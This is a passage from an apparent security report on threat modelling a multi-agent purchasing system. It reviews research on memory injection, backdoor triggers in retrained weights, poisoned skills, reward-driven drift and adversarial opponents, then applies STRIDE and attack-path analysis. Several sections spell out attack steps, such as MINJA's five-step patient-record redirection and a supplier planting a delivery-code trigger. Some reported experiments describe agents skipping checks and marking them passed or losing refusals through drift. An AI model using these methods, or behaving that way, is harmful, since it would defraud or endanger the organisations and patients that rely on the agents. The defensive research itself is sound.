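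The effect of signing messages is also hard to explain, because a tricked agent still signs its own messages correctly. Most of the effect may have come from recording each message's origin.

Limiting tool access by role is easier to trust because ordinary software enforces it, and no agent in the tests managed to use a tool outside its role. It does not stop an agent from misusing the tools its role allows, as WebMASLab's credential manager did. Separate roles therefore help most when the second agent checks the original evidence instead of another agent's summary. Before paying, B should compare the account number with one that H has confirmed, and P should refuse the payment if the numbers differ.

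## Surfaces created by learning

Restarting an agent that cannot learn clears whatever an attacker told it. In a learning agent, the same text may already have become a memory, a skill or a change to the model's weights, which survives the restart. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker with only an ordinary user's access can then have a lasting effect that normally requires tampering with a model or tool before delivery.

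### What a learning agent can change

Lin and colleagues break learning into stages. In the core stages, the agent proposes a change, something evaluates it, and the system saves it. For each part that can change, the analyst asks who can influence each stage. In the purchasing system, for example, the buyer B proposes a skill, the auditor A grades it, and the skill library K stores it.

| What changes | Who can influence it | When the effect appears | How far it spreads | Can the owner undo it? |
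|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone whose text enters the training data; the model's supplier | After the next training run, or when a hidden trigger appears | Every agent that uses the model | Only by restoring an older copy, which loses all later training |
| Long-term memory | Mail senders, websites, other agents | When a later task retrieves the entry | Every agent that reads the store | Yes, if someone finds the entry and everything that came from it |
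| Skills | Whoever shapes the tasks that skills come from | When a similar task comes up | Every agent that uses the library | Yes, if the library keeps old versions |
| Prompts | Whoever influences the feedback that guides rewriting | At the next task | All of that agent's work | Yes, by restoring the old text |
| Reward or grade | Users who give ratings, trading partners, the agent itself | Gradually, or after one misleading success | Everything the agent learns from the grade | Partly; correcting the grade leaves earlier lessons in place |
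| Beliefs about other agents | The other agents, through their conduct | When the agent acts on its trust | Dealings with those agents, or further if agents share ratings | Yes, but not the payments it has already made |
| Which agents exist | Anyone who can cause an agent to start or copy itself | When the new agent gets a task | The whole group | Partly; a stopped agent leaves its notes and skills behind |

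The purchasing system changes its memory and skills, and it learns from A's grades. The other rows of the table apply if the company later retrains a model or lets its agents rewrite their prompts, rate suppliers or start new agents. Most of the effects in the table fall in Chu's two slowest time classes, so a test that ends with the session will miss them.

### Hidden triggers in weights

Suppose the company retrains B's model on records of past negotiations. A supplier's agent can then add to the training data by talking to B. To plant a hidden trigger, the agent includes an odd delivery code in every conversation that ends with B accepting a high price. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what B did, and the code is the best predictor of when B accepted a high price. The retrained B negotiates normally without the code, so it passes ordinary tests, but it may accept a high price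 when the code appears again.

The attacker needs enough of these conversations to pass the company's selection of training data, so a company that trains only on its best deals is harder to attack. Such a company can still inherit a trigger from its model supplier. Chu cites BackdoorLLM, a benchmark that covers eight ways to plant triggers, and NeuroStrike, which attacks individual neurons and has effects that survive later safety training.

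### Memory entries planted by ordinary users

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that a user can plant memories without any access to the memory store. Their attack, MINJA, works on agents that save past questions with the reasoning that answered them, and retrieve similar ones as examples for later users. In a hospital records system, the attacker might want questions about patient A to return patient B's data:

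1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a false explanation, that A's data is now under B's number.
2. The agent repeats this explanation as the first step of its reasoning and looks up B. The system saves the exchange.
3. The attacker asks similar questions with less and less of the explanation. The agent retrieves its earlier exchanges and reaches the same conclusion with less prompting.
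4. In the end, the saved question looks entirely normal, but the saved reasoning still redirects A to B.
5. A doctor asks about A. The agent retrieves the planted exchanges because the questions are alike, and follows their example.

Dong and colleagues tested three agents that used GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Their attempts to plant a record succeeded 98.2 per cent of the time, but the planted records redirected only 76.8 per cent of later questions about the victim. The redirection rate is the better measure of danger, and it ranged from 57.0 to 98.9 per cent depending on the agent and data. The attacks were hard to detect without false alarms. When asked to flag anything risky, GPT-4o caught 123 of 135 attacks on one hospital data set but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions.

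MINJA needs a memory that several users share, and it works less well if that memory already holds correct records. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports that, against a hospital agent using GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62 per cent of the time when the memory was empty, but only 6.67 per cent when it held six earlier records, two of them correct ones about the same patient. The test used only one pair of patients, and the agent found memories by similar spelling, not similar meaning. In Dong and colleagues' own tests, extra harmless records more than halved the success rate on one data set but made little difference on two others. For the purchasing company, this suggests that new suppliers are riskier than old ones, because the shared memory M has no correct entries about them to compete with a false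 one.

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) plants methods in an agent's memory instead of facts. The attack hides code in a project's documentation. An agent that runs the code builds a memory of 110 "successful experiences", of which 10 are unsafe. One of these recommends skipping a data check and marking it as passed. The unsafe entries are labelled "validated" and "safe" and worded like common requests. They made up 9 per cent of the store but 47.9 per cent of the records the agent retrieved over 12 ordinary requests (23 of 48).

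That figure is a share of what the agent retrieved, not of harmful actions. The attack also requires an agent that runs code from a stranger's file, which is a more urgent problem than the agent's memory. Still, the experiment shows that a few well-worded entries can crowd out many sound ones.

The damage a planted memory entry does also depends on how it gets there. *MemPoison* (2026) found that planted entries corrupted ten agents' behaviour in 55 to 67 per cent of cases, and that entries that came through tools or other agents did more damage than those from users. M gets all its entries through another agent, the mail reader R.

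### Bad skills with good grades

An agent can complete a task by unsafe means and save the method because it worked. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and to save this as the standard way of working. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts. The agent follows the saved skill and sends the settings out again.

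The harm recurs only if the agent saves the unsafe method, retrieves it in a later task and follows it. Mao and colleagues tested each step separately. They put agents through nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones, then erased everything except the skill library and gave them three new harmless tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them and 15 caused harm in the new session. All the agents used the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the counts may differ with other models. Learning improved performance on harmless work in 15 of the 21 combinations, so a company that tracked only performance would often have seen an improvement and missed the unsafe skills.

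An attacker who can influence the grade doesn't need to plant a method. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent that remembered its past ratings. Its behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety collapsed within a few rounds. No attacker was involved, but a group of customers could cause the same collapse deliberately by asking for refunds and rewarding the agent with five stars. Dong and colleagues' shopping agent had a similar weakness, because it saved only purchases that the user considered satisfactory, and the attacker was a user.

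In the purchasing system, an attacker could falsify the reports A bases its grades on, or make a purchase look good on whatever A measures. Giving A direct access to payment records helps against a false report, but not against an overpriced purchase that arrives on time.

### Opponents that teach

An opponent can exploit what an agent has learned without sending it any hidden instructions. The early evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) trained opponents against programs that controlled simulated humanoid robots. In one contest, a robot had to run past a blocker. The blocker learned to win by collapsing on the ground in a strange pose, which often made the runner fall over. Retraining the runner protected it against that blocker, but repeating the attack method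 produced another blocker that beat it.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) used a similar method against KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human, and won more than 97 per cent of games. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three.

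KataGo did not learn during those games, so its opponents were exploiting weaknesses left by its earlier training. An opponent can also steer a program that is still learning. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) trained an agent to anticipate how its opponent would learn. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose between cooperating and cheating, the agent learned to extort its opponent. The opponent did best by cooperating, even though the agent took the larger share.

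A supplier's agent, S, could try something similar with B. It offers a small discount whenever B accepts the first price and stalls whenever B asks for time to compare. B gets better results by accepting quickly, so it saves that method, and S then raises its prices. A filter for hidden instructions would not detect this. But the experiments used games with clear scores, and a buyer that runs on a language model may be harder to steer.

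### Drift without an attacker

Drift is a gradual or sudden change towards unsafe behaviour that nobody intended. Shao and colleagues found it in every kind of learning they tested, with models from 2024 and 2025:

- **Weights:** Models that trained on tasks they had written themselves became less safe, even when the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful.
- **Memory:** A coding agent refused 99.4 per cent of harmful requests at first. After it had saved lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming problems, it refused 54.4 per cent.
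- **Tools:** Agents that wrote tools and reused them acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average.
- **Workflow:** A program that optimised a team's division of work cut its refusals from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The new workflow generated several answers and chose the most detailed, which was sometimes the most harmful.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha and Gu, 2026) found that agents with memory broke safety rules more often than agents without it, and that their violation rate rose as they completed more tasks. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), agents scored higher on safety without their contaminated memories.

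Mao and colleagues' experiment helps separate drift from attack. When they replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1 to 1.5 per cent, so most of the harm came from the attack. But drift was not negligible in a separate test of two combinations, where harm averaged 16.0 per cent without any malicious tasks. Mao and colleagues counted harm during harmless requests, whereas Shao and colleagues found that their coding agent became more willing to obey harmful ones.

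Attacks and drift occur through the same surfaces because a learning system saves whatever seemed to work, regardless of why. The only difference in an attack is that someone chooses the experience the agent learns from. This affects which controls are worth adding, because a filter for hostile text does nothing about drift, but a spending limit works against both.

### From one e-mail to a skill

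Suppose a dishonest toner supplier wants the company to stop comparing its prices. It gives its real bank account, so checking the account number before payment won't help.

| Step | Flow | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E-R | The supplier writes that returning customers already get its lowest price and need no competing quotes |
| 2 | R-M | R saves this as a supplier detail |
| 3 | M-B | Six weeks later, B reads the note and buys toner at 15 per cent above the market price |
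| 4 | B-O, O-A | The toner arrives the next day, and A receives a report of a fast, complete purchase |
| 5 | B-K | B saves a skill: order directly from returning suppliers, without quotes |
| 6 | A-K | A gives the skill a high grade, so the library keeps it |
| 7 | K-B | B uses the skill with a paper supplier that never sent a misleading e-mail |

R's note in step 2 accurately summarizes the e-mail. *MemLineage* (2026) explains that this makes filtering difficult because a summary of hostile text looks the same as any other honest summary unless the system records its source. By step 5, the method no longer mentions toner or the supplier. If someone discovers the trick and deletes the note from M, the skill will remain in K, where it now applies to every returning supplier.

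Drift could lead to the same skill. B might skip the quotes once because an order was urgent, get a good grade and save the method. Steps 5 to 7 would be identical, and an analyst who found only the skill couldn't tell which had happened.

### What the defences cost

#### Frozen weights

The company can choose not to retrain its models, which blocks poisoned training data and the kind of drift that Shao and colleagues found in self-trained models. Prevention matters because drift is hard to repair. In their study, extra safety training raised one drifted model's share of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent.

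The drawback of freezing the model is that it never improves from the company's experience, so all learning has to go through memory, prompts and skills. A person can read and edit these because they are text or code, but they can drift too. Shao and colleagues' coding agent came to refuse far fewer harmful requests although its weights never changed. A frozen model also keeps its existing weaknesses, such as those KataGo's opponents exploited.

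#### Provenance on entries

Provenance is a record of where an entry came from. The simplest way to use it is to rank entries from untrusted sources lower. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this on a memory system that the author's company develops. Plain false statements, making up 1.2 per cent of the memory, cut the share of correct answers from 85 to 30 per cent. The system's standard ranking made no measurable difference, because the false statements resembled the questions closely enough to outweigh the penalty for their source.

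Raising the penalty helped, but it created a new problem. The stronger setting took 0.245 points off an untrusted entry, while similarity to the question could add at most 0.45. To outrank a trusted entry, an untrusted one therefore needed a lead in similarity of

0.245 / 0.45 ≈ 0.54

on a scale from 0 to 1. Few entries have such a lead, whether true or false. When most of the untrusted entries were harmless and the answers came from trusted sources, accuracy recovered from about 32 to 70 per cent. When the answers themselves came from untrusted sources, accuracy fell to about 4 per cent. Everything in M comes from e-mail, so this defence would either do nothing there or shut out the whole memory.

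A better use of provenance is to limit what an entry can authorise. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes a system that fixes each entry's origin when the entry is written. An entry from an untrusted source cannot justify a consequential action until something else confirms it. This blocked all 1,152 attempts to reproduce four published attacks, including MemoryGraft, whereas 38.2 per cent succeeded against an unprotected agent. The protected and unprotected agents each completed 264 of 384 harmless tasks. Confirming entries is extra work, but removing that step made the agent less useful. In the purchasing system, B could use an unconfirmed note to find out which supplier sells toner, but not to skip getting quotes. The skill in K would have to inherit this limit from the note.

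Srivastava and He suggest that an agent should sign its own successful experiences and ignore unsigned ones, though they did not test this. A signature would stop a stranger from adding entries directly, but it would not stop the toner skill, which B itself wrote after a successful purchase. *SMSR* (2026) combines signatures with a vote among several answers, each based on a different part of the memory. In a test where the agent itself wrote the false entry, the attack's success rate fell from 65.3 to 5.3 per cent, probably mostly because of the vote.

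#### Expiry

Old entries can lose influence or disappear after a set time. This limits how long a false note lasts and removes outdated facts. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can get around this by planting the entry just before the victim's question.

Expiry also deletes correct information, which helps defend against false entries. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues' attack failed most often when the memory held correct records about the same patient. If the company deletes all supplier details after six months, there may be no correct record left to counter a new false one. Expiring unconfirmed entries quickly and keeping confirmed ones would be safer.

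#### Review before saving

Comparing an entry with other information works better than reviewing its wording alone. Karunanidhi's filter caught 83 per cent of hidden instructions in a separate test but none of the 360 false statements, because nothing in a sentence's wording shows that it is false. In *MemPoison*, a consistency check at the moment of saving reduced corruption to 20 per cent, and a language model acting as reviewer reduced it to 18 per cent. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that an attacker can defeat checks that rely on agreement among memories by planting enough false entries to form a majority.

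Mao and colleagues built SafeEvolve, a reviewer that removes unsafe steps when an agent saves a skill and retires skills that later cause harm. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, also checks that the skill still works after the change. The table compares both with two existing security tools and a control that judges skills only by their usefulness.

| Control | Harm in the new session | Work completed in the new session |
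|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SecureClaw | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve reduced harm the most but also lowered the share of work completed by 12.7 percentage points. SecureClaw, which relies on fixed rules, was almost as safe and increased the amount of work completed. The three lowest harm rates represent only 6, 7 and 8 harmful results in 150 tasks, so they don't establish which tool is safest. SafeEvolve's one clear advantage is that agents retrieved unsafe skills in 8.7 per cent of tasks, compared with 24.7 per cent under SecureClaw.

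Review can even improve learning. *MemGuard* (2026) checks memories, gives risky ones less weight and retires those that are out of date or conflict with others. It beat the strongest competing memory system in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 2.4 to 7.9 percentage points on the three benchmarks that measure task completion. The tests did not measure resistance to attack.

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured how four defences affected a system when nobody was attacking. None caused a detectable loss of accuracy, although the tests could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. All four together increased the use of tokens, the units of text that models process, by 4.5 per cent. But a filter that checked memories at retrieval withheld at least one memory from 14.9 per cent of questions, and a blind reviewer who examined 50 of the withheld memories found a good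 reason to withhold only 2. The provenance check showed no drawbacks only because every message counted as coming from the user, so it had nothing to reject.

#### Rollback

If prevention fails, the company can restore an earlier version of M or K. Restoring a whole store erases everything the agents have learned since that version, including useful lessons. The company also needs to know when the trouble began, which in the toner example was six weeks before the first bad purchase.

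Links between entries make a smaller repair possible. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes Zep Agent Skills, a system that links each part of a skill to the task records that support it. If someone deletes one of those records, the system withdraws the skill until somebody repairs it. The purchasing company would need such links across both of its stores, connecting the e-mail to R's note, the note to the toner purchase, and the purchase to the skill. Deleting the note would then withdraw the skill as well, and B would go back to asking for quotes.

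## Running the enumeration: element by element, then path by path

To cover the purchasing company's whole system, an analyst can make three passes. The first examines each element of the diagram on its own, the second follows an attacker's influence from its entry point to the harm, and the third looks for harm that needs no attacker.

### First pass: one cell at a time

The purchasing system has 31 elements, so checking each one against all six STRIDE categories would mean filling in 186 cells. Liebl and colleagues explain that security engineers introduced STRIDE per element to save time, because some elements are more prone to particular threats than others. With the chart by Hernan and colleagues, the purchasing system has 100 cells, compared with 57 for the web shop.

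| Kind of element | Elements | Categories | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes | O, R, B, A | All six | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| Outside parties | H, E, W, S, P | Spoofing, repudiation | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Stores | M, K | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Flows | The 20 flows | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 20 × 3 = 60 |

The chart comes from Microsoft's experience. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, traces it to an unpublished analysis of known vulnerabilities and makes "no claim of universal applicability" for it. It covers the problems for which Microsoft issues updates, and other organisations may extend or replace it. Shostack adds a repudiation cell for any store that serves as a log, because an attacker may delete the entries. The chart in his 2014 book, which Rose-Hulman's *STRIDE* reproduces, has a question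 mark in that cell. If the company drew its purchase log as a third store, it would add four cells, including repudiation, instead of three.

#### Turning a cell into a written threat

Each cell starts as a broad question, such as whether someone could tamper with B's payment orders. It should end as a specific threat or as a written reason for not listing one. Microsoft once asked its teams simply to brainstorm, but found that this worked much better with some structure, according to Microsoft's *STRIDE chart* (2007). Six of the 100 cells might look like this:

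| Cell | Result | What the analyst writes |
|---|---|---|
| H, spoofing | Threat | Someone logs in with H's stolen password and approves a purchase from their own firm |
| B, repudiation | Threat | B makes a bad payment, and no record shows whether O's task, a web page or a saved skill led to it |
| M, tampering | Threat | An employee who can open M's files replaces a supplier's account number with their own, and B pays it |
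| B-P, tampering | Threat | Someone resends an old payment order, and P pays the supplier twice |
| B-W, information disclosure | Accepted | Websites can see what B searches for and guess what the company will buy, but B cannot shop without searching |
| O-A, tampering | Not applicable | O and A run in one program, so anyone able to alter their messages already controls both. Reopen if either agent moves to another machine |

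The resent payment order is easy to miss. If B's connection to P is encrypted, nobody on the network can alter an order, so the analyst may close the cell. Hernan and colleagues recommend threat trees, which break each pairing of a category with a kind of element into more specific questions. For tampering with a flow, one question is whether an attacker can resend a valid message. In their example, a salesman submits the same sales figures twice to win a trip to Hawaii. To defend against resent payment orders, B can give each order a unique number, and P can reject any order whose number it has already seen.

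A "not applicable" entry is only as reliable as the reason given for it. Hernan and colleagues discuss a flow that, like O-A, stays inside a trust boundary. They say a theorist would skip it, while a practitioner would reply that anything can fail. As a compromise, they suggest examining it with less effort than an exposed flow. They also warn that whoever drew the diagram may have wrongly assumed that both ends are on the same machine. A colleague can check that assumption if the analyst has written it down.

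Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* takes the stricter view that every flow is at risk from all three of its threats, even if the owner doesn't care about them. On this view, most of the cells without a threat should be marked "accepted", and the company should record who accepted the risk.

A finished cell also supplies two of the three labels the company uses to classify threats, the component and the failed property. For the employee's change to M, these are M and integrity. The analyst only has to add the third label, persistence, which in this case is cross-session.

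#### One interaction at a time

STRIDE per interaction examines each flow together with its source and destination, so the purchasing system has 20 interactions to examine instead of 31 elements. In *Interaction-based Privacy Threat Elicitation*, Sion, Wuyts and colleagues (2018) compare the two approaches for the privacy method LINDDUN and find that working by element leads analysts to miss some threats, list others that cannot occur and record some twice.

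All three problems can occur in the purchasing system. B has only one spoofing cell, but someone could pose as B to O, S, P or K, resulting in a false report, a leaked price offer, a payment or a planted skill. An analyst who thinks of one of these may consider the cell done. R has an information-disclosure cell, but R never replies to mail, so it cannot leak anything to a sender that way. B's searches reveal the company's plans, and an analyst could list this under either B or B-W. Hernan and colleagues accept such duplicates and call a little redundancy "great".

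Experiments have not settled which approach works better. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022), 45 master's students in 22 teams analysed a home-monitoring system. Teams that worked by element listed an average of 5.3 correct and 11.3 incorrect threats, while teams that worked by interaction listed 5.9 correct and 9.5 incorrect. The original experiment, with 110 students, had slightly favoured working by element. Neither study found a significant difference in the share of threats that were correct or in correct threats per hour, and the replication could not show that the two approaches were equivalent. The averages are not very informative, because one team produced 63 of the 135 incorrect threats in the by-element group.

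The purchasing company can therefore choose whichever method is more convenient. Working by element is simpler and suits the system as a whole. Working by interaction is worth the extra effort for B, which takes part in 11 of the 20 flows.

### A bad payment that breaks no rule

Suppose a genuine toner supplier's agent, S, falsely tells B that the supplier's prices will double at midnight. B has a task to buy toner and a generous spending limit, so it buys three years' supply and pays at once.

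S is who it claims to be, so there is no spoofing. Every message arrives as its sender wrote it, the log records each step, nobody learns a secret and no service stops. B has permission to buy toner. Even if an analyst found a good defence for each of the 100 cells, the company would still have a storeroom full of toner it doesn't need. Augment Code's *AI Agentic Threat Modeling*, a software company's guide, describes this kind of failure as an agent using "legitimate capabilities against you".

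*Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), an article by the security firm Bishop Fox, attributes STRIDE's difficulty with agents to its assumption that each element has a fixed role. An agent acts as a process, a data store, a flow and an outside party at once, and one program may trust an agent that attacks another. The article uses the example of an agent that books business travel. STRIDE works well while the agent only looks up approved airlines and staff profiles in an internal database, because replacing it with an ordinary program would barely change the threats. Once the agent deals with airlines' own systems, the firm recommends adding MAESTRO.

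An agent's mixed role doesn't require extra cells, since processes already get all six categories, but it is another reason to treat every agent as possibly hostile when filling in the cells.

#### Adding a category

Huang considers STRIDE a good starting point but thinks it needs new or adapted categories for agents. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a category, A, for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, unsafe use of tools, misuse of memory and subverted reasoning. Applying it only to the four agents would bring the purchasing system to 104 cells, and extending it to the two stores and the 16 flows that can carry instructions would bring the total to 122.

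The new letter, A, would probably have led the analyst to think of the toner purchase. But A is a collection of techniques, whereas each original category describes the failure of one security property, which hints at a defence. Poisoned memory and unsafe tool use both belong in A, even though they need different defences, and poisoned memory already counts as tampering with M.

ASTRIDE is also a program that fills in the cells automatically. Three AI models each examine an image of the diagram, and a fourth combines their answers. Bandara and colleagues trained and tested the three on about 1,200 computer-generated records, whose threat labels were also computer-generated. Good results on such data would show that the models had learned to reproduce those labels, but not that they could find the threats in a company's own diagram.

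#### Changing what the letters mean

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) keeps the six categories and gives each a new meaning. The right-hand column lists threats to the purchasing system that the new meanings would leave out. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) used the name STRIDE-AI earlier for a different method, which starts from the assets in a machine-learning project.

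| Category | Meaning in the 2026 version | A threat it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone imitates a trusted model | Someone uses H's stolen password |
| Tampering | Someone poisons data or a model | Someone resends a payment order |
| Repudiation | Nobody can trace an output to its source | S denies a price it agreed to |
| Information disclosure | Someone recovers training data from a model | A log contains B's payment key |
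| Denial of service | Someone exhausts the model's computing resources | Someone cuts the connection to P |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gets a model to break its safety rules | A skill opens a folder it has no right to open |

The new meanings should therefore supplement the old ones. Even then, they fit the toner purchase poorly, because B broke no safety rule when it bought toner.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried their method on one chatbot, which read customers' e-mails. They identified indirect prompt injection as a likely threat, and two defences then cut the success rate of 50 attack prompts, each run three times, from 80 to 15 per cent. This is better evidence for the defences than for the new categories, since most security teams would have thought of prompt injection anyway. The figures also look rounded, because one published rate is 85 per cent of 30 attempts, which is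 not a whole number.

*LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems that use language models, also adapts the six categories and adds a severity score that depends on the system under analysis. For instance, an attack that wastes the model's tokens scores higher in a system where the attacker needs no special privileges.

#### Reading the old categories broadly

Defenders of STRIDE can reply that the toner purchase fits the existing categories. Hernan and colleagues define integrity as data and resources changing only "in appropriate ways by appropriate people". A supplier is not an appropriate person to change B's purchasing plans, so S tampered with them. S also got B to spend company money that S had no right to spend, so B is a confused deputy and the attack is an elevation of privilege.

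This is a good answer to where the threat belongs, although even specialists classify such threats differently. Sophos' *Unravelling the attack surface of AI systems* lists prompt injection under both spoofing and tampering, whereas Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz put it under elevation of privilege. In *ISADM*, a threat-modelling method for financial technology, Hasan, Shajeeb and colleagues (2025) accept that one technique may fit several categories and leave the choice to the analyst.

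The reply is weaker when the aim is to find the threat in the first place. An analyst who reads "B, tampering" will probably think of someone changing B's program code. The company can fix this by writing two questions into each agent's cells:

- **Tampering:** Whose text could change what this agent decides?
- **Elevation of privilege:** Who could get this agent to use its permissions for them?

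That makes eight questions for four agents, and the number of cells stays at 100.

Shostack's *PHANTOM-B* (2026) offers a longer set of reminders. It keeps STRIDE for the whole system and adds eight headings for the parts that use a language model: prompt injection, hallucination, treating the model as a person, answers that nobody can explain, training problems, over-reliance, missing security engineering and bias. The headings are meant to prompt ideas rather than serve as categories, so a threat need not fit any of them neatly. In one example, an expense claim includes a story about a grandmother who found it better to approve her employees' extravagant expenses than to argue. An agent with no other controls then approves a stay at the Ritz. A filter that looks for commands might miss the story because it contains none.

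Applying eight headings to each of four agents would add 32 questions, which is still manageable. But none of the headings covers messages between agents or shared memory, so the company would need another way to find attacks that use those.

### Second pass: from a starting point to a harm

Hasan and colleagues point out that attackers rarely reach their target directly. Each step on the way may look harmless. Augment Code's guide gives the example of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which injected instructions led the assistant to send out internal files without the user doing anything. According to the guide, an analyst who applied STRIDE to each component would have found nothing wrong, but applying it to the whole path would have revealed the problem.

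To trace such paths, the analyst starts with the 5 of the 20 flows that come from outside: H-O, E-R, W-B, S-B and P-B. The analyst then picks a harm, such as a bad payment through the payment service (P), and follows the arrows towards it, asking at each step whether the content of one flow could affect the next. Five routes lead from mail senders (E) to P without visiting any element twice. All begin with E-R and end with B-P.

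| Route between E and P | Stores | How an e-mail could affect a payment |
|---|---|---|
| R-O-B | None | R's summary persuades O to assign B a bad purchase |
| R-M-B | M | R saves a false detail, and B relies on it |
| R-M-O-B | M | R saves a false detail, and O includes it in B's task |
| R-O-A-K-B | K | R's summary makes O's purchase report too favourable, so A gives a bad skill a high grade and B reuses it |
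| R-M-O-A-K-B | M, K | A false detail in M makes O's report too favourable, with the same result |

Four of the five routes pass through a persistent store, so a log of one session may show only part of them.

Blocking R's writes to M would remove three routes and leave R-O-B and R-O-A-K-B. Blocking any other flow between the company's own agents and stores would remove fewer. A person would then have to enter every supplier's details if R couldn't write to M, so the company may prefer to let R suggest entries for someone to confirm.

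The other outside parties have shorter routes. H has two, through O-B and O-A-K-B, while W and S each reach P through B alone. In total, the four parties have nine routes, all ending in B-P because only B can pay. A check on that flow is therefore more useful than a check anywhere else, provided it tests the right thing. Comparing account numbers would stop a payment to an unknown account but would still allow the purchase of three years' supply of toner.

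#### Routes that go in a circle

Counting only routes without repeats keeps the list short but omits routes that involve learning. For example, the route by which a supplier's e-mail became a skill visits B twice. The analyst should therefore add two longer versions of each route that reaches B, each with one turn around a different learning loop, so the five routes from E give ten longer ones.

Another loop starts and ends at P. A payee who can write the payment reference can put a false claim in it. B reads the claim in P's confirmation and then makes its next payment incorrectly. A search for paths that visit no element twice would miss this one because P is both its start and its end.

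#### Attack trees and attack graphs

An attack tree organises the same information by starting from the harm and working backwards. Suppose the root is "P pays a false account". An attacker could pose as B to P, alter B's order or get B to send the wrong number, and any one of these is enough. Getting B to send the wrong number works only if the false number reaches B and nothing compares it with the number H confirmed. The company can therefore block this branch by preventing either condition, and adding a comparison at P is much easier than closing every route by which a number could reach B.

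Trees become repetitive when routes share steps. R's write to M is part of three routes, so it would appear in three branches. In an attack graph, each step appears once and connects to every step it makes possible. For example, "M contains a false account number" would lead both to "B reads the number" and to "O puts the number in a task".

Software can build such graphs for computer networks. *Adversary-as-Agents* (Dey, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) describes MulVAL, which uses data on how machines are connected and configured to list multi-stage attacks. Bayesian attack graphs add the probability of each step, given the steps before it. An analyst could apply the same idea to agents, but whether R's summary persuades O is much harder to test than whether one machine can connect to another.

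According to Dey and colleagues, these methods also share the weakness of treating the attacker as fixed, when a real one switches to another route if the company blocks the first. In their simulations of wireless networks, a threat ranking that allowed for the attacker's reaction had an average correlation of 0.34 with the disruption that attacks caused, while rankings based on catalogues stayed near zero. That correlation is modest, and it comes from wireless networks rather than purchasing agents, but the advice to redo the analysis after each new defence is sound. For example, once the company controls R's writes to M, R-O becomes the obvious way in.

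#### Why routes multiply, and how to prune them

Suppose every agent in a group of n can write to every other. A route between two particular agents can pass through any selection of the remaining n − 2, in any order. If k agents lie in between, there are (n − 2)! / (n − 2 − k)! possibilities, so the total is

Σ (n − 2)! / (n − 2 − k)!, for k from 0 to n − 2

For four agents, this is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. The table compares this total with the number of STRIDE cells for the same agents and the flows between them.

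| Agents | Cells | Routes from one agent to another |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 5 |
| 5 | 90 | 16 |
| 6 | 126 | 65 |
| 8 | 216 | 1,957 |
| 10 | 330 | 109,601 |

A patient team can fill in 330 cells, but 109,601 routes are too many to examine by hand. Real systems have fewer links than this, and the analyst can shorten the list further by choosing one harm at a time and removing the routes that could not cause it.

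In the earlier example of the payment to a false account, we can rule out some routes by looking at what each flow carries. A-K carries only a grade, which cannot deliver an account number, so this rules out the two routes through A and K. Permissions may rule out others. If ordinary software stops O from putting an account number in a task unless H has confirmed it, R-O-B and R-M-O-B are ruled out too. That leaves only R-M-B, which the company can close by holding new bank details for review before B can read them.

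A rule in an agent's prompt is not a good reason to remove a route, because the text that travels along it may cause the agent to ignore the rule. Agentic Threat Modeling's *Case Studies*, a set of worked scenarios based on an OWASP guide, similarly advises that preventive controls should not depend on a language model complying.

The analyst has to repeat the pruning for each harm. If the harm is that B stops comparing prices, the routes through A and K come back, since a high grade keeps a bad skill in the library. The analyst should also record each removed route and the reason for removing it. If A starts adding written comments to its grades, for example, A-K will carry text, and the company will have to review those routes again.

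### Third pass: harm with no compromised part

Suppose O assigns B an order for printer paper and hears nothing for an hour. O concludes that the order failed and assigns it again. B had already placed the order, but its report was late, so the company now has twice as much paper as it wanted. There was no hostile text to trace, and each agent acted reasonably on the information it had.

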